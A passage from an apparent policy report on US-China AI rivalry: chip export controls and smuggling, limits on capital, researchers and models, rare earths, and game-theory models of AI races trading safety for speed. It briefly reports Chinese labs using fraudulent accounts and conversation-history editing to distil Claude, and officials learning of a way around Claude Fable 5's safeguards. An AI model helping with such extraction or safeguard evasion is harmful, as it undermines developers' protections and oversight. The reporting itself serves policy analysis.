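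Huawei's output is the most direct test of that prediction. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly six million for Nvidia. Its best chips are about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022. In total, Huawei will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. China's overall disadvantage is smaller, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use American chips and chips from other Chinese makers.

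Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, mainly because of controls on chipmaking tools. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, still can't buy EUV machines, and China probably won't have its own before 2030. To compensate, Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips into one system, whereas Nvidia links 72 in a rack at full speed. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't use this technique until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same with better circuits in 2028.

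The controls have brought Huawei customers, but Beijing was spending heavily on self-sufficiency in chips years before the first American rule, and Huawei is now shorter of manufacturing capacity than of customers. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, an H200 sold to a Chinese company adds to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. Huang's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories had spare capacity and needed buyers. His argument also covers only chip sales, so someone could accept it and still support controls on chipmaking tools.

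Smuggling makes it hard to judge whether denial works, because the rules have never fully kept restricted chips out of China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so those chips would be equivalent to about a million H100s. All the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will be equivalent to about 750,000 H100s, so on these rough figures China has gained more compute from several years of smuggling than it will from Huawei this year.

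The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. China lists goods by where they were made and Taiwan lists them by their next stop, so a large mismatch means that servers are travelling through other countries. This isn't necessarily illegal, because the figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary machines and hard to explain if the trade is legal. Nanos and colleagues put the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They sell data on the chip industry and keep some of their evidence for subscribers, so outsiders can't fully check the total.

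Critics can fairly say that these leaks show how hard the rules are to enforce, but the leaks also mean that better enforcement could have a large effect. The reaction to November's rule suggests that it can, at least where the middlemen are banks and large manufacturers with a lot to lose, though small smugglers will be harder to deter.

Beijing's behaviour is the biggest problem for the argument about leverage. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended Chinese leaders. That September, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia designed for China. Hart reports that Chinese buyers were still avoiding American chips a year later, even where licences existed, and blames the export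 controls. China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, about four and a half times June's total, with planned investment of $532 billion over five years.

The United States can't keep China dependent on its chips if the Chinese government has decided not to be dependent. American controls helped persuade it, so Huang may have been right about the danger in 2022, but lifting the controls now wouldn't undo the decision. Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips, as their demand for rented and smuggled ones shows. Renting chips abroad suits both the companies and the government, because the companies get good chips and Huawei keeps its protected market at home. Cutting off those rentals therefore hurts Chinese developers more than refusing H200 licences that Beijing doesn't want them to use.

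The evidence on compute favours supporters of the controls, at least until about 2030, but the evidence on how much the extra compute has improved American models is weaker. The United States has seven to nine times China's compute, yet its models lead by only roughly half a year. The copying of American models and the use of smuggled and rented chips partly explain why the lead is not larger. Ahmed attributes recent signs of a widening gap to export controls, an immature Chinese chip industry and the crackdown on distillation, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed.

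A cleaner test of denial should come after 17 February, when data centres that already serve Chinese companies will need licences. Moonshot AI expects its releases to slow if it loses its computing power abroad. If BIS refuses most of the licences and Chinese laboratories still release models on their usual schedules, the case for denial will be much weaker.

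## Restricting capital, people and models

The two governments withhold more than chips from each other. The United States also limits investment in Chinese AI companies and the movement of researchers, and this summer it briefly limited access to its best models. China imposes similar limits, and it controls metals that American manufacturers can't easily buy elsewhere.

### Capital

The US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies since 2 January 2025. Depending on the technology, American investors must stay out of a deal or report it afterwards, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. The AI rules depend partly on how much computing a model's training took. They ban investment in a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations and require a report above 10^23. If the developer builds the model for military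 use, intelligence work or mass surveillance, the ban applies regardless of the amount of computing.

DeepSeek's V3 falls between these limits. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, and V3 used 37 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion fragments. That makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the ban's threshold. On this test alone, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek when R1 came out, as long as it told the Treasury within 30 days.

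The rules cover share purchases, loans that convert into shares, joint ventures and new operations in China, but not publicly traded shares. An investor who breaks the rules risks a fine of about $378,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is larger. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the Treasury can force the investor to sell.

The programme began as an order from President Biden, which a later president could have revoked. Congress wrote it into statute in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which runs for seven years. The existing rules stay in force until the Treasury replaces them, which it must do by March 2027. The act adds Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela to the countries covered, according to Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded*. It also requires the Treasury to look for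 deals that investors failed to report, and authorises a new kind of investment sanction, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains.

Most of the American money had left before these rules took effect. CSET found in a 2023 study that US investors took part in deals worth $40.2 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, or 37 percent of all the money those companies raised. But American venture capital investment in China as a whole fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data firm PitchBook. Supporters of the rules worry less about the money than about the contacts and advice that come with it. Those are harder to replace, but nobody has measured how much losing them has affected Chinese developers.

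Chinese developers still have far less money than American ones. Zhipu and MiniMax raised roughly $560 million and $620 million in their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion a month later, about 25 times as much as the two together. The investment rules can explain only a little of this gap, since investors also value revenue, and American developers have much more of it. Chinese developers also have other sources of money. A November report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that state capital backed the spread of Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek's founder has complained about chips rather than money.

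The start-up Manus ran into restrictions from both governments. In March 2025 its parent company, Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, relying heavily on Anthropic's Claude. Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that spring, and the US Treasury reportedly asked whether the deal broke the new rules. Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that it didn't, partly because Manus built on other companies' models instead of training its own. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore, which let it avoid the American limits, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

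Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, but Beijing still treated it as a Chinese company. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China while the sale was under review. In the spring China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order*, 2026). The founders were back in control by September, though it was still unclear who would own the company. Tencent was a candidate to become its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

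Beijing got what it wanted, except that it couldn't take back whatever Meta's engineers had already learned. But this may hurt China later, because a Chinese founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has a reason to leave China before starting a business. Moving an existing business to Singapore no longer looks safe.

### People

American policy towards Chinese researchers has been erratic. Since 2020 a presidential order has barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the transfer of civilian technology to its armed forces. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but in August Trump said 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled foreign workers, for applicants outside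 the country. The fee makes Chinese researchers more expensive to hire, though it was not aimed mainly at China, since Indians receive about 70 percent of H-1B approvals and Chinese about 12 percent.

The chip rules of October 2022 also restrict Americans. Citizens, permanent residents and anyone on American soil need a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of some Chinese factories within days. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies at the time. The rule forced people in such jobs to consider giving up either their job or their citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, gave up his American citizenship, so China kept his expertise.

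China tries to keep its experts at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Beijing also wants to attract foreigners. Its K visa, available since October 2025, lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. Many Chinese people complained about the visa online because the country's own graduates were struggling to find work.

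Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that, of 100 leading AI researchers who had taken their first degrees in China and worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The sample leaves out everyone who never came, and that group is growing. The think tank MacroPolo, whose first study covered 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, found that 11 percent of top AI researchers worked in China that year and 28 percent in 2022.

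Some Chinese laboratories, such as DeepSeek, depend little on American training. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half, 111, had studied and worked only in China. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, most for just a year. No American visa rule could have kept the 111 from DeepSeek, though some of the 49 might have stayed in America if staying had been easier.

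Turning away a researcher can hurt a country more than its rival, because the researcher can go to work for someone else. Suppose the United States has 60 top researchers and China has 40, and Washington turns away five Chinese researchers who would have come and ten who are already among the 60. If all 15 work in China instead, the United States ends up with 50 researchers instead of 65, and China with 50 instead of 35. When Washington blocks a sale of chips, by contrast, American companies lose revenue but keep the chips.

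There is some evidence that scrutiny of Chinese-born scientists drives them to leave the United States. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecuted scientists for spying and for hiding Chinese ties. Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75 percent after it began. The pandemic also pushed scientists to go home, so the initiative doesn't explain all of the increase. Xie and colleagues also analysed a survey of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent, in which 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, though worried people were probably more likely to respond.

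Spying is a real problem, though. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese start-ups. One employee can steal years of work, so laboratories have good reason to limit who can open which files. The risk of theft is a much weaker reason to turn away researchers because they're Chinese, since nearly all of them would add to American research.

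### Models

American developers shut out Chinese customers before their government asked them to. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got round its ban with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which they used for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

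If each exchange produced 2,000 fragments of text, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2 percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Copied answers can't replace the bulk of a model's training. They are most useful afterwards, when a developer teaches the model to reason and finish tasks, because a follower can skip some of the compute-heavy experiments that the leader ran. Distillation could therefore undercut the chip controls, as Reuters noted in its November review of Chinese papers and patents. The House Committee on Homeland Security went further and concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. It added that American companies are helping to supply training data for Chinese ones.

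In October Anthropic made Claude harder to copy. One measure, described in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), stops users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. Washington had not yet put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and the House committee has since called for penalties. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) attributes delays at Z.ai and DeepSeek to US developers' defences against copying and to new limits on overseas data centres. Both tightened within about six weeks of each other, so the delays don't show how much each contributed.

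The American government's own attempt to withhold models lasted less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on public sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from it and from Mythos 5, a more tightly restricted model. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

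Anthropic understood that the government acted because officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Jacob Helberg, a US official, later said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe, according to a July article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2026). By 27 June the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos to trusted cyber defenders, and three days later it lifted the restrictions on both models.

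The episode is poor evidence about denying models to China, since Anthropic already banned Chinese customers. It does show that a government can withdraw a closed model within hours, and that the method is imprecise if developers can't check their users' nationality. China stood to lose only its fake accounts, whereas allies and American companies lost the whole product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks, which would make a narrower order possible.

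In July, Beijing was considering its own limits on exports of model weights, training data and chip designs, as well as ways to stop Western companies from buying advanced Chinese technology firms (Reuters, *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports*, 2026). Officials had also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones.

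The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The bans would cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data. Designs for AI chips with stacked or closely packed components would need a licence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

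Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a paid connection to the developer's computers, but the developer would need a licence to install it on a customer's machines abroad. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) explains that open-source releases would get automatic licences. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls. The draft therefore protects the main way Chinese AI wins users abroad. It would also give Beijing a licensing system it could tighten later by making approval for open models less automatic. Public comment closed on 15 November, and no final version appears to have followed.

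### Rare earths as denial in return

China's best response to the chip controls is to restrict exports of rare earths. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply and makes an even larger share of the powerful magnets that contain them. Hard drives, robots and chipmaking machines use these magnets. The trade is small in value, so China loses little by refusing to sell, but a factory that runs out of magnets has to stop.

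In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Magnet exports fell by about three-quarters in two months, and Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week. Howard Lutnick later said that the return of H20 chip sales in July was part of a deal over magnets. In October Beijing announced much wider controls, including a rule on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on the list.

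China twice got the United States to relax its controls by withholding rare earths or threatening to. American chip controls have slowed Chinese developers but haven't produced a comparable concession from Beijing.

Using this leverage also weakens it by pushing buyers to develop other suppliers, much as Jensen Huang argues about chips. China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by financing Lynas, an Australian mining company. Japan's dependence on Chinese supplies fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but that took more than a decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that cheap Chinese supplies couldn't bankrupt it.

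### Which inputs are easiest to withhold and hardest to replace

| Rank | Input | Withholding it | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare earths and magnets | Easy for China | Years |
| 2 | Advanced chips | Possible, with large leaks | Until 2030 or later |
| 3 | Closed models | Quick, but copying continues | Months |
| 4 | Capital | Easy for the United States | Quick, except for contacts and advice |
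| 5 | People | Hard without self-harm | Slow, but China trains many |

Rare earths rank first because one government controls nearly all the refining and a shortage halts production within weeks. Chips are harder to replace, since China can't yet make the EUV machines that print the best ones, but smugglers and foreign data centres have given China access to many. The order could reverse within a few years, because the chemistry of refining is well known and American and allied plants will probably open before China has its own EUV machines.

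A closed model is the quickest input to cut off, but it is also among the quickest to replace. Withholding one delays a rival for about as long as it takes to copy the model or build an equal, which has recently been several months. Better defences against distillation could lengthen the delay.

Capital ranks low because one investor's money is nearly as good as another's, and the Chinese state is willing to provide it. The exception is a company that wants an American buyer, as Manus did, because few other buyers will pay as much.

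People are the lowest priority for restriction, even though a good researcher takes many years to train. Washington can refuse visas, but China gains most of the people Washington turns away. Beijing can hold researchers' passports, which keeps current staff in the country but gives Chinese students abroad a reason not to return.

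## Models of racing with a safety cost

Chips, money and people limit how fast a country can build AI. Rivals can also influence how carefully it chooses to build. The safety cost is the speed or money a developer gives up by taking precautions. A developer working alone loses some time by being careful, but one with a rival close behind could also lose the race, so it may take risks it would otherwise refuse.

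Physicists working on the first atomic bomb faced this choice. In 1942 Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) attributes the decision to go ahead partly to American fear of a German bomb. That fear explains the hurry of the early years better than it explains the test, because Germany had surrendered in May.

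### Capability, safety and enmity

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, can show when rivalry makes people less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that most later work on AI races starts from. It has five parts:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI. Chance decides it, and every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, is equally likely.
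2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins by building its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that ruins every team.
5. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e.

The letter e stands for enmity, or how much worse a team rates a rival's safe win than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. With an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

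A team without rivals wins whatever it does, so its expected payoff is s and it chooses complete safety. Any lower level of safety in this model is therefore due to competition.

Taking full precautions lowers a team's score by one point, so a capability gap of 0.2 between two teams is a lead that a fifth of full precautions would use up. If the United States were six months ahead and full precautions took 30 months, the gap would be 0.2. If the precautions took a year, it would be 0.5.

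### How the gap sets the leader's safety

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader has chosen a safety level s. To win, the laggard has to save enough on safety to make up the gap, so its own level must be just below s − gap. Winning this way is worth s − gap to the laggard, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's safe win. The laggard will undercut the leader if

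s − gap > (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to s > gap / e. To stay ahead, the leader has to pick a level that isn't worth undercutting, and the highest such level is

leader's safety = gap / e, up to a maximum of 1

If the gap is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and both teams begin with complete safety, the laggard can win by dropping its safety to just under 0.8. That is worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 for losing. The leader then cuts its own safety to get back in front, the laggard cuts again, and so on until the leader reaches 0.4. At that point the laggard would have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is also worth 0.2, so it has no reason to continue. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice alone, and it carries a 60 percent risk of disaster.

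With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule and the same reason, without the intermediate algebra. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later derived the rule as a special case of a more general model. They add that the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, which agrees with the 0.2 in the example. The laggard's safety level doesn't affect the danger in this model, because only the winner switches on its AI. The loser might run its system too, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter.

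Enmity matters as much as the gap. Halving enmity to 0.25 in the first example doubles the leader's safety to 0.8. Denying a rival chips might widen the gap, which would raise safety, but also increase enmity, which would lower it.

Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms value a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar they keep. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect as one of about 0.31. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The result depends on the losers trusting a winner that may by then be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

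### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Own capability only | Full information |
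|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, not knowing where they stand never makes teams less safe. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has only a weak reason to do it. When neither team knows, both choose a safety level of μ / 2e, up to a maximum of 1. But a team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win.

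A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of c / (1 + e), again up to 1. Stronger teams are therefore more careful, and a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak. With full information, even two strong teams are reckless if their capabilities are close. As the range of possible capabilities widens, it becomes unlikely that two teams are close, but even less likely that both are weak. Full information is therefore the most dangerous condition in the second row of the table. At lower enmity the order can reverse, as in the third row.

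These results assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by making the chance of winning

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference in score and m is how decisive a small lead is. In their main example, full information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. If luck matters more than that, a team gains little by cutting corners even when it knows the race is close, and publishing capabilities is the safer policy.

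The United States and China don't exactly fit any of the three conditions. Each can test the models the other releases but has to guess at the ones the other keeps private. Neither set of results therefore settles whether the two countries would be safer if they knew more about each other.

### Safety research that raises the risk

Teams in the 2013 model each make one decision at the same time, whereas Stafford and colleagues model two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. It also has some chance of advancing to the next of three levels of knowledge, and at the top level the technology is perfectly safe. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

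They find that making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both states can hold back until they learn more. Between 17 and 20 percent, only the laggard waits. Below 17 percent, both always deploy the strongest version they have. Safety research that reduces the risk of a single deployment from 21 to 16 percent would make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would stop waiting. Reducing the risk further, say to 5 percent, would make the race safer again. These figures describe the safest equilibrium available at each level of risk, and the two states might settle into a worse one.

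Their other main finding is that a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a fair chance of winning. This contradicts a simple reading of the 2013 model, in which a close race is always the most dangerous. The laggard gambles on a version it barely understands, whereas if it caught up, it could get the same power from a version it understood better. At moderate enmity, or if the laggard's chances are hopeless, it prefers to wait, and then the danger rises when it catches up.

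The finding about laggards applies only if a weaker AI, deployed early, could beat a stronger one. That seems plausible for some cyberattacks but much less so for superintelligence, where the laggard might have nothing worth deploying. The results stay largely the same without the assumption that the final level is perfectly safe.

### Copying whoever is winning

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that developers copy whoever is doing well, rather than working out the best reply to their rivals as Nash equilibrium requires. Pairs of developers race through many rounds towards a large final prize, and earn a small profit in each round. Safe developers pay a cost and move at normal speed. Unsafe ones pay nothing and move faster, but each has some chance, p, of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A third type starts out safe and then copies its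 opponent's last move.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the profits earned along the way. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two developers of the same type split the prize equally, but an unsafe pair reaches it sooner, and each unsafe developer has a probability p of losing its half. Both are better off being unsafe if 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, or p is below about 33 percent.

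An unsafe developer does even better against a safe one, because it takes the whole prize. Against one opponent of each type, an unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes in total and a safe developer wins half a prize. With its extra speed, the unsafe developer earns 4.5 times as much as the safe one before setbacks. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads when 4.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which means when p, the risk of a setback, is below about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would do better if everyone were safe, but developers who copy more successful ones end up unsafe. Han and colleagues think regulation can help in this range and would be pointless or harmful outside it.

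In a long race, profits along the way matter more, and safe behaviour usually prevails without regulation. When the risk is small, it can even become more common than is good for the developers themselves. In a short race with more than two competitors, regulation helps under a wider range of conditions.

In the basic model, a setback harms only the developer that caused it. The results for short races are the same if the harm also spreads to its rivals. But the calculation includes only the racers' gains and losses. A public that would share the harm of an AI disaster but little of the prize would want regulation at risks well below 33 percent.

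### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

All these models assume that the competitors are racing. Governments could instead agree not to race, and whether such an agreement would last depends on which of two well-known games describes their situation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15 percent risk that the winner loses control, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and, if the winner takes everything, 0 to the rival. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be far larger than the gain from winning.

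If the states are equally capable and C is 1, their equations give country A these payoffs (B's are the same with the roles reversed):

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| A races | 0.57 | 0.28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). The same is true for B, so both race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

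If C is 4, the payoffs become:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| A races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. A now prefers to pause if B pauses, and to race only if B races. A mutual pause is stable because neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, so the states need some reason to trust each other before they will pause. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is a stag hunt.

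With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when C passes about 1.6. Above about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced. If a rival's safe win were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the first threshold would fall to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win has nearly the same effect, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. So a pause becomes easier to keep if governments fear losing control more, fear coming second less, or are less sure that cutting corners would help them win.

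How much A must trust B also depends on C. If C is 2, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 79 percent likely to pause. If C is 4, 31 percent is enough.

Both governments need to share the fear, however. Suppose A puts the cost at 4 and B puts it at 1. B will race whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race as well, because its payoff is −0.18 if it races and −0.31 if it holds back. Persuading only one government that superintelligence is dangerous wouldn't change the outcome unless that government's fear became extreme.

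The 2013 model gives a similar answer if its payoffs are put on the same scale. It values a disaster at 0 and a team's own safe win at 1, so a worse disaster appears as lower enmity. When the winner takes everything, the conversion is

e = 1 / (1 + C)

A cost of 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5 and a cost of 4 to an enmity of 0.2. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 1.

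Roussel and colleagues use their model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, and that growing public and expert concern is bringing one closer. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their equations are easy to check, but the word "pause" overstates what they model. Even when both states pause, one always goes on to win safely, and two equally capable states each have a 50 percent chance of winning. The model therefore describes a careful race better than a moratorium, and a state that thought a pause would end its chances of winning might value it differently. Their evidence of growing concern is also selective, since it includes Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has revoked.

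### A disaster too large to matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion: fear of a shared disaster won't slow a race at all. Two states have to decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability p the AGI is safe and the first state wins a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. If the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

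first state: p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

second state: −(1 − p) × D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I / p, however large D is. But deployment is worth its risks only if the first line is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − p) × D) / p. Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

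Suppose p is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. States will rush to deploy for any prize above 12.5, although only a prize above 37.5 justifies the risk. If the prize is 25, going first has an expected value of −10 and going second −20, so a rational state goes first even though it expects a net loss. If D is 1,000 instead, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without deterring any state from rushing.

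A state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × D. If D is 100, this reduction equals the whole cost of deployment, so the state would go first for any prize, however small. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In this version, a larger potential disaster speeds up the race.

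The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't, so waiting protects nobody. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both states would get 0 for the time being, which is better than −10, and the size of the disaster would again be a reason to hold back. Tan accepts that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a costly enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable, can describe the period before a race begins. Tan's own model describes a race already under way. A nuclear standoff differs from both because a country that doesn't launch first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

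The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is mostly about what a government believes its rival would do. Tan's model applies if officials in Washington are certain that China will build AGI as fast as it can. If they think China might stop when the US does, the situation could be a stag hunt.

### Rivals who can see and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models a race in which a competitor can slow down for a while, watch what its rival does and speed up again if necessary, which neither of the previous models allows. The competitors are two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more advanced of the two firms' AIs is ahead of safety knowledge,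 both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

A firm can race at full speed or pace itself, staying level with safety knowledge. Racing adds 1 − g to its speed. Advancing at full speed makes a firm's profits grow at a rate α, while a rival advancing at full speed reduces that growth by β. These numbers give two cutoffs for the yearly risk of disaster from racing:

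lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

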